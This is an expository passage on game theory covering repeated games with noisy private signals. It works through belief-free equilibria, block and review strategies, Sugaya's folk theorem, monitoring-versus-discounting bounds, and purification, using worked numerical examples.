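| Error ε | V_G | V_B | p and q at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.500 |
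| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.116 | 0.510 |
| 0.05 | 0.944 | 0.056 | 0.139 | 0.556 |
| 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.185 | 0.625 |
| 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.833 |

At ε = 1/4 the two values meet at 0.5, so Bob can no longer threaten Ann with a lower payoff. For smaller ε, the strategy works at every δ from the value in the last column up to 1, with p and q adjusted accordingly. At ε = 0.05, Sekiguchi's mixture can approach a payoff of only 0.84, and patient players need restarts or interleaved games to use it.

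The loss of 0.056 comes from mistaken punishment. Defecting gains Ann 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.9, so a bad signal must lower her expected payoff by 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 to offset the gain. Even if she always cooperates, this happens in 5 per cent of periods. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, report that no other equilibrium of this kind does better in the prisoner's dilemma. They also show that two firms that compete in many markets can sometimes earn more per market by reacting to the whole pattern of bad signals.

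Under the two-state strategy, cooperation eventually breaks down. At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, both players stay in the Good state for about 72 periods on average. When Bob moves to the Bad state by mistake, Ann is as likely to follow him as he is to come back. Mutual defection then lasts as long on average as mutual cooperation did, so in the long run the players spend equal time in each. The breakdown barely affects the payoff of 0.944, because a payoff 72 periods away has a weight of only 0.0005. With δ = 0.99, p is smaller and the first spell of cooperation lasts about 790 periods.

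### Beliefs that drop out

Suppose that both players start in the Good state and Ann's first signal is bad. She knows that Bob cooperated and that the signal is an error. Under grim trigger, punishing him gave her a payoff of 0.20 and ignoring the signal gave her 0.52. Here she believes that Bob is still in the Good state with probability 0.993, and she gets 0.938 whether she cooperates or defects. Her strategy moves her to the Bad state with probability 0.139, and she has no reason to deviate. She is responding to a signal she knows is meaningless, which the fifth assumption of Matsushima's theorem rules out.

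The same holds for any belief and any plan. If Ann thinks that Bob is in the Good state with probability μ, she gets

V_B + μ(V_G − V_B)

whatever she does from now on. By the four equations, changing her action in one period leaves her payoff the same in each of Bob's states. As with the one-shot deviation principle, the same then holds for any longer series of changes.

The argument also holds after Ann's own deviations. If she defects in the first period, Bob stays in the Good state with probability 0.868 and her payoff from the next period on falls to 0.827. But she gets 0.827 whatever she does next, so continuing with the original strategy is still a best reply. It is therefore enough to check one period at a time in each of Bob's two states, without working out Ann's beliefs after each private history. The strategy is optimal under every belief that any definition of PBE allows, so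 the choice of definition does not matter here.

The equations depend on the probability that Bob misreads Ann's action, but not on whether she misreads his at the same time, so the same p and q work whether the errors are independent or tend to coincide. Grim trigger, by contrast, is an equilibrium only if the errors are closely correlated.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004; journal version 2005), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, use this property as a definition. An equilibrium is belief-free if, after every pair of private histories, each player's remaining strategy is a best reply to the other's. As Heller (2017) puts it in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, a player would still be content with his strategy if he secretly learned the other's history. Every belief-free equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium. Permanent defection by both players is a trivial example,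 because it is the best reply to itself whatever either player has seen.

The drawback is that p and q must fit δ exactly. If Bob uses the probabilities for δ = 0.9 and Ann is slightly more patient, she strictly prefers to cooperate in both of his states, so she never punishes him. This is why Cavounidis and colleagues, who require one strategy to work at every high δ, find only permanent defection.

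### Each player sets the other's payoff

Ann's payoff depends on Bob's state and not on her own, so Bob can give her any payoff between V_B and V_G by starting in the Good state with the right probability. She can do the same for him. Suppose they want Ann to get 0.8 and Bob 0.3, again with ε = 0.05. Bob starts in the Good state with probability (0.8 − 0.056)/0.889 ≈ 0.84, and Ann starts there with probability 0.275. Each is willing to start in whichever state is drawn, because it affects only the other's payoff.

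The players can reach every pair of payoffs with each payoff between 0.056 and 0.944. As Wolitzky explains, the equations have a unique solution under perfect monitoring, and it changes only slightly when signals become slightly noisy. The range for each payoff therefore approaches 0 to 1 as the errors vanish.

Any starting state for Ann also forms an equilibrium with any starting state for Bob. Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, calls this interchangeability. Ely and colleagues prove more generally that if the players' sets of optimal actions in each period are the same in two belief-free equilibria, then Ann's strategy from one and Bob's from the other form an equilibrium.

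### Letting one player defect for free

The square covers two-thirds of the area of the folk theorem's payoff set in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The missing payoffs are unequal, with the most extreme giving 1.5 to one player and 0 to the other. Olszewski shows how to reach them in the standard game with 1 added to every payoff.

He starts with an even simpler strategy for equal payoffs. Each player cooperates after a good signal and defects with probability β after a bad one, remembering nothing older. Defecting gains Ann 1 today. It raises the chance of a bad signal by 1 − 2ε, each bad signal raises the chance that Bob defects tomorrow by β, and a defection by Bob lowers her payoff by 2. She is indifferent when

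1 = δ(1 − 2ε) × β × 2,

which gives β ≈ 0.617 at δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. If both cooperate in the first period, each gets 0.944 again.

To favour Ann, suppose that she defects in every second period and Bob does not respond. She then strictly prefers to defect in those periods, so she can respond to Bob only in the others, yet he must be willing to cooperate in every period. When she can respond, she would have to defect with probability 0.617 if the more recent signal was bad and 0.686 if the older one was. If both were bad, these would add up to 1.30, which is more than a probability can be. The sum falls towards 1 as the players become more patient and the signals more accurate, but it always stays above 1.

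Slightly more time for responses solves the problem. Ann defects without being punished in m out of every 2m + 1 periods, and both players are indifferent in the other m + 1. In the limit, she gets (3m + 1)/(2m + 1) and Bob gets 1/(2m + 1). With m = 1 these are 1.33 and 0.33, and with m = 10 they are 1.48 and 0.05. A larger m requires a higher δ and more accurate signals.

Ely and Välimäki prove that belief-free equilibria can come arbitrarily close to every feasible payoff above the minmax level in the prisoner's dilemma, if the players are patient enough and the signals accurate enough. Piccione describes his own result as a partial folk theorem. Like Sekiguchi's result, both require more accurate signals as the target payoff approaches the edge of the set of such payoffs. But neither needs a public random number, and Ely and Välimäki's theorem holds however the gain from defecting compares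 with the loss from being cheated.

### A formula for any two-player game

In Olszewski's schedule, Ann has one optimal action in some periods and two in others. Ely and colleagues call the sets of actions that are optimal in a period, whatever the players have seen, the regime of that period. A regime A allows Ann the actions A₁ and Bob the actions A₂. When signals are nearly accurate, two numbers describe what it can do for Ann:

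M₁ = the maximum, over Bob's mixtures of actions in A₂, of Ann's payoff from her worst action in A₁;

m₁ = the minimum, over the same mixtures, of Ann's payoff from her best action in the whole game.

M₁ is the most that she can get. She has to be willing to take every action in A₁. When Bob is already giving her the highest future payoff available, he can make her indifferent only by reducing it after the better actions, so she ends up with what the worst action in A₁ gives her. Similarly, m₁ is the least she can get, because the most Bob can do to punish her best reply is keep her at her lowest future payoff. M₂ and m₂ are the corresponding payoffs for Bob.

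Olszewski's proof that these numbers limit equilibrium payoffs takes a few lines. Let W_t be the highest payoff that Ann can have from period t on, over all of Bob's possible histories. Then

W_t ≤ (1 − δ)M₁ + δW_{t+1},

where M₁ belongs to the regime of period t. Applying this in every period shows that Ann's payoff is at most the average of M₁ over all the regimes, weighted by discounted time. By the same argument, it is at least the average of m₁. Each choice of weights therefore gives a rectangle of possible payoffs for Ann and Bob.

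The standard prisoner's dilemma needs only two regimes and their mirror images.

| Regime | Ann's m₁ and M₁ | Bob's m₂ and M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions optimal for both players | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Only D optimal for Ann, both actions for Bob | 0 and 2 | 0 and −1 |

The second regime cannot work alone, because Bob's payoff would have to be both at least 0 and at most −1. If it has weight w and the regime in the first row has weight 1 − w, Ann can get anything from 0 to 1 + w, and Bob anything from 0 to 1 − 2w. At w = 0 these payoffs form the square. As w rises to 1/2, the upper corner of the rectangle moves from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0). These rectangles and their mirror images, with Ann and Bob swapped, fill the folk theorem's entire payoff set.

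Ely and colleagues prove that patient players can reach all such rectangles whenever some choice of weights leaves both players with M strictly above m. If there is no choice that leaves even one player with M above m and neither with M below it, the players can do no better than take turns at equilibria of the one-period game. (A special case in between arises only if a player has a dominant action whose payoff never varies.)

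Each player needs at most two states if a public random number selects the regime, and very patient players can use a fixed cycle of regimes instead. Ann's continuation payoff depends only on Bob's private history, so the standard recursive methods work again. More accurate signals never shrink the set of belief-free payoffs, whereas in Pęski's setting finer signals can reduce cooperation.

### Why most games fall short

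Ely and colleagues find that the prisoner's dilemma is an exception and that in most games the formula gives only some of the payoffs the folk theorem allows, even as the monitoring errors approach zero. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which only Bob is tempted to defect.

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann plays D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

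If the players see each other's actions, grim trigger gives each of them 2 whenever δ ≥ 1/2. In a belief-free equilibrium with noisy signals, Ann gets at most 4/3, however accurate the signals are.

To deter Bob, Ann must sometimes defect in response to her signals, so in some periods both of her actions must be optimal. If Bob cooperates for certain in such a period, Ann gets 2 from C and 0 from D, and he can make her indifferent only by later taking away the 2 she gains from C. It is best for her if he instead cooperates with probability 1/3, which gives her 2/3 from either action. Bob gains 1 by defecting in any period in which Ann cooperates for certain, and a defection by Ann lowers his payoff by 2. Given the weights, she must be free to respond in at least half of all periods. Her average payoff is therefore at most (2 + 2/3)/2 = 4/3.

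This problem doesn't arise in the standard game. Whatever Ann does, she gets at least 1 if Bob cooperates and at most 0 if he defects, so he can reward or punish her with his current action. In most games, how much Bob's action helps or hurts Ann depends on her own action.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players get 2 and 1 if they both choose the first player's favourite activity, 1 and 2 if they both choose the second's, and nothing if they choose differently. Olszewski shows that belief-free equilibria give only weighted averages of the three equilibrium payoffs of the one-period game, which are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). These averages include every efficient outcome but omit pairs such as (1.3, 0.7), which the folk theorem allows.

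Sometimes belief-free equilibria also exclude the efficient outcomes. Ely and colleagues give a game in which the payoffs are (2, −1) and (−1, 2) in the top row, and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in the bottom row. Alternating between the two cells of the top row would give each player about 0.5. The only equilibrium of the one-period game gives each of them 0.2, and so does every belief-free equilibrium, however patient the players are. If both actions are optimal for both players, M and m both equal 0.2, so neither player can reward or punish the other, and combining this regime with others does not help.

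Olszewski notes that the simple construction does not extend easily to three or more players. Yamamoto has nevertheless characterised the payoffs for almost perfect monitoring and approximated full cooperation in games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Matsushima relaxes the indifference requirement so that it applies only at the start of each long phase of play.

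## Reviewing play in blocks and the general folk theorem

In most games, belief-free equilibria cannot achieve all the payoffs in the folk theorem because they keep the players indifferent in so many periods, and noisy signals lower the equilibrium payoffs further. Both problems shrink if the players review each other's play less often.

### Indifferent only at the start of a block

In 2006 Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved the folk theorem for general games with almost perfect private monitoring. They divide the game into blocks of T periods. For each block, a player has a generous strategy that gives the other player a high payoff and a harsh one that gives him a low payoff. At the start of a block, both strategies are best replies whatever the other player has seen. Inside the block the players are no longer indifferent, so they can follow a schedule that would be impossible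 if every action had to be optimal in every period.

Consider again the game in which only Bob is tempted to defect, where he gets 3 and Ann 0 if he alone does so. Belief-free equilibria give Ann at most 4/3. With blocks, the players could use these schedules:

| | Bob is generous | Bob is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is generous** | both always cooperate: 2, 2 | both cooperate in 60% of periods, Bob alone defects in the rest: 1.2, 2.4 |
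| **Ann is harsh** | both cooperate in 60% of periods, both defect in the rest: 1.6, 1.6 | both always defect: 1, 1 |

Ann gets at least 1.6 if Bob is generous and at most 1.2 if he is harsh, whichever strategy she uses. Bob gets at least 2 if Ann is generous and at most 1.6 if she is harsh. Each player's payoff therefore depends mainly on the other's choice, and the other player can offset the effect of the player's own choice by changing strategy between blocks. When Bob is generous, for example, Ann gets 0.4 more by being generous too. With blocks of ten periods and δ = 0.99, Bob cancels this advantage by turning harsh with probability about 0.106 after a block in which she was generous, so both of her strategies are worth 1.6.

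The players can now reach any pair of payoffs that gives Ann between 1.2 and 1.6 and Bob between 1.6 and 2. To give Ann 1.5 and Bob 1.8, Bob starts generous with probability 3/4 and Ann with probability 1/2. Other schedules bring both payoffs close to 2.

The players announce their strategies through their first actions in the block, so that each knows which schedule to follow. Suppose Ann thinks Bob has turned harsh with probability 0.106, and her signal in the opening period shows that he defected. She is then 92 per cent sure that he is harsh if signals are wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 99.9 per cent sure if they are wrong once in ten thousand times. When monitoring is almost perfect, players can therefore be confident enough to coordinate inside the block and to punish anyone who leaves the schedule. The block must be long enough for this punishment to outweigh the gain from deviating.

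With more than two players, each player controls the payoff of the next player in a fixed order. A suitable set of schedules exists around any payoff inside the feasible set and above the minmax level if payoffs satisfy Fudenberg and Maskin's full dimensionality condition. The theorem therefore covers payoffs such as 1.3 and 0.7 in the Battle of the Sexes, which belief-free equilibria cannot achieve.

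### Counting signals over a long review

Hörner and Olszewski's result still requires accurate signals. Inaccurate signals can be informative together if a player collects many of them before reacting. Radner used this idea in 1985, and Matsushima later applied it to private monitoring. In these review strategies, each player counts signals over a long phase and then decides whether to punish.

*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) gives an example in which a player sees a good signal with probability 0.6 if the other cooperates and 0.3 if the other defects. Suppose Ann and Bob play the standard prisoner's dilemma with these signals. If Bob reacts to each signal separately, each bad signal must lower Ann's future payoff by 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 to offset her gain of 1 from defecting. Even if she always cooperates, he sees a bad signal in 40 per cent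 of periods, so she would lose an average of 1.33 per period, which is more than cooperation is worth.

Now Bob counts his good signals over a whole review and compares the count with a target. If the count falls short, at the end of the review he lowers Ann's future payoff by about 3.33 for each missing signal. Otherwise he leaves it unchanged. This follows a scheme that Sugaya (2011) describes for independent signals in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*. The target must be somewhat above the count Bob expects when Ann cooperates. If the two were equal, the count would reach the target about half the time, and additional good signals would then not raise her payoff. The table sets the target four standard deviations above the expected count and ignores discounting within the review.

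| Periods in the review | Expected good signals | Standard deviation | Target | Average loss per period | Ann's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 219 | 9.4 | 256 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 49 | 6,196 | 0.065 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 490 | 601,960 | 0.0065 | 0.99 |

The loss per period falls in longer reviews because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of periods. A review a hundred times as long needs a margin only ten times as large, so the loss per period is a tenth as large.

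If the signals are conditionally independent, Ann learns nothing about Bob's count from her own signals. Throughout the review, she thinks the count has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching the target. Cooperating therefore nearly always raises her future payoff by 0.3 × 3.33 ≈ 1, and a penalty very slightly above 3.33 is enough to make her cooperate in every period. If she has already defected, the count is probably lower, and her incentive to cooperate is slightly stronger.

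Bob imposes the penalty by becoming harsh in the next phase with a small probability. With a review of 10,000 periods and δ = 0.999999, this probability averages less than 0.1 per cent. He is willing to do this because he is indifferent between his two strategies at the start of each phase.

*Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004) uses reviews to prove the folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma when signals are conditionally independent but need not be accurate. A player can make up for poor signals by collecting more of them, unlike in the results of Sekiguchi and of Ely and Välimäki.

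Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, extends the result to a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Each player takes a single action throughout a review phase, and this action must be optimal whatever happened earlier and whichever constant actions the others are taking. Each player's signals must also distinguish all combinations of the others' actions. With five players and two actions each, each player needs at least 16 possible signals.

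In a larger group the players must also agree on whom to reward or punish, so Yamamoto has them communicate through their actions in some phases. A player might disrupt this by switching actions partway through such a phase, so that Bob and Carol read his message differently. Bob and Carol therefore use an additional phase to agree on what they think happened. The same payoffs can still be achieved in equilibrium if the signals are only nearly independent. But outside the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria often give only some of the folk theorem's payoffs, for much the same reason as ordinary belief-free equilibria.

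### When a player can guess the count

If the signals are correlated, Ann can learn something from her own signals about how Bob is judging her. Suppose that when both cooperate, both see a good signal with probability 0.5, only Ann does with probability 0.1, only Bob does with probability 0.1, and neither does with probability 0.3. Each still sees a good signal 60 per cent of the time. But if Ann's signal is good, Bob's is good with probability 0.83, and if hers is bad, his is good with probability 0.25.

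Suppose a review lasts 365 days with a target of 256 good signals, and after 340 days Ann has seen 320. She expects Bob to have seen 320 × 0.83 + 20 × 0.25 ≈ 272, and she is about 99 per cent sure that he has already reached the target. Nothing she does in the last 25 days is likely to matter, so she prefers to defect.

Such a run of luck is very rare, but it has positive probability, so an exact equilibrium has to allow for it. If Ann starts defecting, her actions reveal something about her signals. Bob may try to work out from his own signals whether she has started, which may change what he wants to do. Ann must then consider what he has concluded about her, and so on. Sugaya calls this a chain of learning. He points out that with arbitrary correlation, no approximately efficient punishment scheme can make a player cooperate after every history. The players must therefore sometimes stop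 cooperating and coordinate on when to do so.

Matsushima (2002) avoids the problem when the correlation comes only from a common shock that nobody observes. Suppose two firms both sell less in a recession. If each counted weeks of low sales, a firm with poor sales would suspect a recession and expect to fail its rival's review. Each should instead count an event whose probability depends on the rival's price but not on the state of the economy. For example, a firm might count weeks in which unusually few of its regular customers return, if a recession makes them buy less but not change suppliers.

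Matsushima shows that such events almost always exist if each firm has enough possible signals relative to the number of possible shocks and rival prices. He concludes that firms can sustain a full cartel without communicating, contrary to Stigler's view that secret price cuts would undermine it. The method fails with public signals, because each firm then sees exactly what its rival counts.

### Sugaya's theorem

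Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves the folk theorem for two-player games with private monitoring for almost all signal distributions, provided that each player has enough possible signals. The players need neither cheap talk nor public random numbers. In 2002, Kandori had called the question "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory".

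"Almost all" means that the theorem may fail for special distributions, but these have probability zero if the signal probabilities are drawn at random. The requirement on the number of signals is more restrictive. In the 2011 working paper, Sugaya assumes that each player has at least twice as many signals as all players together have actions, which means eight in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, though six are enough for the proof. The examples with one good and one bad signal do not meet this condition, but Matsushima's theorem covers them when the signals are conditionally independent.

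Only the two-player theorem has appeared in a journal. Sugaya's February 2011 working paper, *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, covers any number of players but defines the minmax payoff using pure strategies only. The November 2011 version allows the punishers to randomise. Its main text works through a special case, a two-player prisoner's dilemma with cheap talk and public random numbers. The complete proof is in supplementary material of 38 sections.

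The proof combines reviews with Hörner and Olszewski's blocks. Each phase has three parts.

1. The players announce whether they are being generous or harsh.
2. They play a fixed number of review rounds, each lasting T = 1/√(1 − δ) periods. At δ = 0.9999 a round has 100 periods, and at δ = 0.99999999 it has 10,000. Each player plans to keep to one action throughout a round.
3. They report what they saw during the phase.

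All three parts require the players to send messages through their actions. If Bob receives a good signal with probability 0.6 when Ann cooperates and 0.3 when she defects, she could cooperate for 100 periods to send one message and defect for 100 periods to send another. Bob expects 60 good signals in the first case and 30 in the second. With a cutoff of 45, he misreads her about once in a thousand times. With 400 periods and a cutoff of 180, he misreads her less than once in a billion times. But Ann never sees his signals, so they can never be certain that they agree on the message.

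Suppose Ann and Bob are both generous and a round has 10,000 periods. If Bob counts more than 6,500 good signals, well above the expected 6,000, he stops judging Ann for the rest of the phase. She would then like to defect. He therefore sends her a message after each round saying whether he is still judging her. He also sets her penalties so that she gets the same payoff either way, so she has no reason to try to influence his count.

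Ann compares this message with her own evidence. Suppose her signals, correlated as above, lead her to expect that Bob counted at most 6,250. The probability that he counted more than 6,500 is then less than one in a billion, while a message that lasts 100 periods is wrong about one time in a thousand. If the message is that he has stopped judging her, she nearly always concludes that it is a mistake and continues to cooperate. If her signals lead her to expect a higher count, she follows the message.

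This breaks the chain of learning. If Ann follows a message she has misread, Bob has almost certainly received a signal of the error, and he then adjusts her future payoff so that she is indifferent between all her actions. She can therefore keep following the message even if his later behaviour suggests she misread it. If Bob does not act as she expected after she sends a message, she assumes he misread it, since this is far more likely than a mistake in her own inference. Bob has no reason to send a false message, because whenever Ann lets a message guide her, she makes him indifferent too. This happens rarely enough to have little effect on the average payoff.

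At this point each player's strategy is only approximately optimal, and the reports at the end of the phase make it exactly optimal. Bob uses Ann's report to adjust her future payoff slightly, so that her prescribed play is a best reply after every history. To keep her honest, he imposes a small penalty proportional to the squared difference between what he saw and what her report implies he should have seen. The mean minimises expected squared error, so she does best to report her true history. The result is an exact sequential equilibrium.

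### Testing when everyone sees the actions

It is hard to imagine anyone using the review strategies in these proofs. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, propose a much simpler scheme for games in which everyone sees every action. The players agree on the probabilities with which they randomise, but they see only the resulting actions, so they cannot tell from a single action whether somebody has changed the probabilities. They therefore run a statistical test on the record of play and switch to permanent punishment if it rejects the agreed probabilities. The paper compares this to anti-doping programmes, which follow an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions when natural variation is no longer a plausible explanation.

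In one version, the players test after every period and limit the total probability of a false alarm over the infinite game to a chosen level, such as 1 per cent. This gives a Nash equilibrium if players can deviate only by permanently changing their probabilities. A player who cheated only at certain times might do better.

In the other version the players test separate batches of periods. This deters every kind of deviation and gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it does not limit false alarms over the whole game. If each batch has a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent, the players have a 63 per cent chance of wrongly imposing a permanent punishment within 1,000 batches. In the reviews above, by contrast, small penalties are common and a player who turns harsh can become generous again.

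Both versions use weaker definitions of equilibrium that let players ignore histories of very low probability. Sugaya also begins with approximate optimality, but his players use their reports to make it exact. Capitaine and colleagues avoid the coordination problem because everyone can run the same test on the same data and knows when punishment begins. Players with private signals could not use this scheme directly, since each would have different data.

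### How much patience and information cooperation needs

The folk theorems concern players who are almost perfectly patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, limit what is possible at a given δ. In every Nash equilibrium, with public or private signals,

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is a player's average gain in the current period from a particular deviation, such as always defecting. The payoff variance measures how much his payoff varies from period to period. If everybody always cooperated, the payoff variance and the right-hand side would both be zero, so players with noisy signals cannot cooperate all the time.

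Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the distribution of signals. For each signal, take the difference between its probability with and without the deviation, square it and divide by its probability without the deviation. Then add up the results. If a player defects when he should cooperate and signals are wrong with probability ε = 0.05, detectability is

(0.95 − 0.05)²/0.95 + (0.05 − 0.95)²/0.05 ≈ 0.85 + 16.2 ≈ 17.

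Nearly all of this comes from the bad signal, which is rare when the player cooperates. At ε = 0.45, detectability is 0.1²/0.55 + 0.1²/0.45 ≈ 0.04, about 420 times lower.

For the standard prisoner's dilemma, let K be δ/(1 − δ) times detectability and w the average of the two players' payoffs. Adding the inequalities for Ann and Bob gives

w ≤ K(1 − w)(4 + w) for any w of at least 1/2.

If K is below 1/5, the inequalities leave only permanent defection. (Sugaya and Wolitzky simplify their result to w ≤ 1 − 1/(5K), with a minimum of 1/2. This is accurate for large K but does not follow from their inequality when K is small.)

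| Signal error ε | Detectability | Limit on w at δ = 0.9 | Limit on w at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17.05 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 0.45 | 0.040 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.49 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.45, players need a δ of at least 0.83 to cooperate at all, compared with 1/2 when they see each other's actions. The upper limit is loose when signals are accurate. At ε = 0.05 and 0.20, it is well above the 0.944 and 0.667 that the two-state strategy achieves, so the true maximum at δ = 0.9 may lie anywhere in between.

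The proof starts from the fact that a player resists a deviation only if his future payoff varies enough with the signals. This variation must come from differences in his later payoffs, and because of discounting it cannot come too late. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up these requirements over the whole game. Their bound grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ), whereas earlier bounds, derived from one history at a time, grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999, the square root is 100, while 1/(1 − δ) is 10,000.

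Wolitzky explains the square root using reviews. A review can usefully last about 1/(1 − δ) periods, which is 10,000 at δ = 0.9999. The standard deviation of the count is then about 50, so the probability that any one signal decides whether a player passes is at most about 0.8 per cent, and the whole future cannot depend strongly on every signal.

The limit applies even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately tells each player what to do, so it depends on the total amount of information, not on who holds it. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a converse: when detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ and no signal is too rare, players can reach nearly every payoff that is better for all of them than the equilibria of the one-period game. This result requires public signals, so it does not show how patient players with private signals must be.

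*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies groups in which each member's behaviour is subject to some independent noise. It measures the information in the public signal by its channel capacity, the most the signal can reveal about what the members did. For a fixed δ, the capacity needed for cooperation grows in proportion to the size of the group, N. Random audits that publicly reveal the behaviour of a few members each period come close to the best use of limited information. If the group punishes everybody together, as in a price war, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with N, which makes collective punishment impractical for large groups.

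### When private information helps

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, use an example with δ = 1/6 to show that impatient players can do better under private monitoring than they could if they saw each other's actions and also had a mediator who sent private recommendations.

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays M | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
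| **Ann plays U** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Ann plays D** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays T** | 0, 3 | 6, −3 | −6, −3 |
| **Ann plays B** | 0, −3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

The payoffs add up to more than 3 only if Ann plays U and Bob plays L. Ann gains 1 by switching to D, and since she cares little about the future, only a large reward in the next period can deter her. That reward has to be the 6 she gets from playing T against M, with probability at least 3/5. If Bob sees that she has played U, he knows that T is likely and plays L instead of M. Ann then doesn't get the reward, so she does not play U.

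Now suppose Bob receives only a private signal. Ann plays U with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, while Bob plays L. Bob always sees the signal m after U, and sees m or r with equal probability after D. In the next period Ann plays T if she played U, and B if she played D. When Bob sees m, he thinks U and D equally likely, because 1/3 equals 2/3 × 1/2. He therefore expects T and B with equal probability, so L and M both give him 0 on average and he is willing to play M. Ann gets 2 + 6/6 = 3 by playing U and 3 + 0 = 3 by playing D, so she is willing to randomise.

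Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that such cases cannot raise the best payoffs in two-player games if the players are moderately patient. They must be patient enough that, for some feasible payoff pair, neither player would ever deviate in a single period if he expected his payoff from that pair for obeying and his minmax payoff for deviating. This holds for δ ≥ 1/2 in the standard prisoner's dilemma and for δ ≥ 19/25 in the example above. Under this condition, for every equilibrium payoff pair with private signals, the players could reach a pair at least as good for both with perfect monitoring and a mediator.

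The mediator can make even the harshest punishment credible. Suppose he sees all actions while the players see only their own. He usually recommends the agreed actions, but occasionally recommends others at random. If Ann deviates, he tells Bob in every later period to play the action that holds her to her minmax payoff. Bob cannot tell these instructions from the random ones, so he never learns that he is punishing anyone.

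## Whether indifference survives small changes

In the two-state strategy, Ann gets the same payoff whatever she does, so she is willing to act on a signal she knows to be meaningless. When δ = 0.9 and signals are wrong 5 per cent of the time, her indifference requires Bob to start punishing with probability 0.139 after a bad signal and to forgive with the same probability after a good one. If the game differs even slightly from the one Bob chose these probabilities for, Ann will prefer one action and may stop responding to her signals.

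### When nobody knows exactly how patient the players are

Suppose Ann defects once. She gains 1 today, but Bob is then less likely to be in the Good state tomorrow, by 0.9 × 0.139 = 0.125. His cooperation is worth 2 to her, so she expects to lose 0.25 tomorrow. The effect then shrinks by 13.9 per cent a period. Seen from today, her total loss is

0.25(δ + 0.861δ² + 0.861²δ³ + …) = 0.25δ/(1 − 0.861δ).

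| Ann's δ | Gain from defecting today | Total later loss | What she prefers, whatever she has seen | Bob's p and q that would make her indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1 | 0.95 | defecting | 0.154 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | neither | 0.139 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 1.05 | cooperating | 0.124 |

The last column comes from the formula p = (1 − δ)/(δ(1 − 4ε)), which gives a different p for every δ. If Ann's δ is 0.91 and Bob keeps p at 0.139, she cooperates after every signal. Bob then faces no punishment, so he has no reason to cooperate.

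Cavounidis and colleagues look for strategies that remain in equilibrium at every high δ. They call these Blackwell equilibria, after David Blackwell's work on decision problems, and give several reasons for wanting this property. Players may not know how long their relationship will last or what interest rates will be. A player may also represent a group, such as a firm or a political party, whose members are not equally patient. In a Blackwell equilibrium, all members who are patient enough agree on what the group should do.

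Their proof shows that the problem in the table is general. Let d₀ be the difference between Ann's current payoffs from two plans, d₁ the difference between her expected payoffs in the next period, and so on. She is indifferent at a given δ if

d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + … = 0.

A power series that equals zero throughout an interval has only zero coefficients. If Ann is indifferent between the two plans at every high δ, then d₀ must be 0, so the plans give her the same payoff today. In the prisoner's dilemma, C and D never give the same payoff, so only permanent defection survives with conditionally independent signals.

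The requirement that indifference survive small changes matters more as the players' information gets worse, because they then depend more on randomising. Under perfect monitoring, it only raises the lowest payoff to which some punishers can hold their target. Under public monitoring without a public random number, it rules out any randomising that is not an equilibrium of the one-period game, for almost all payoffs and signal probabilities. Cavounidis and colleagues leave open what survives when private signals are correlated.

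### Private tastes

Economists' standard defence of equilibria in which players randomise is called purification. In 1973 John Harsanyi proved that, in almost all games, such an equilibrium approximates one in which players have slightly different private tastes and nobody needs to randomise.

In the earlier game, two doves get 4 each, two hawks get 0, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses hawk with probability 1/2 and is indifferent. Suppose each player also gets a small private bonus for choosing hawk, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.1. A player then chooses hawk if the bonus is above 0.048 and dove if it is below. Almost every player strictly prefers one action, but because the bonuses vary, an outsider sees hawk 52 per cent of the time. If the bonus is at most 0.01, the figure is 50.2 per cent, so the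 original equilibrium describes the result well.

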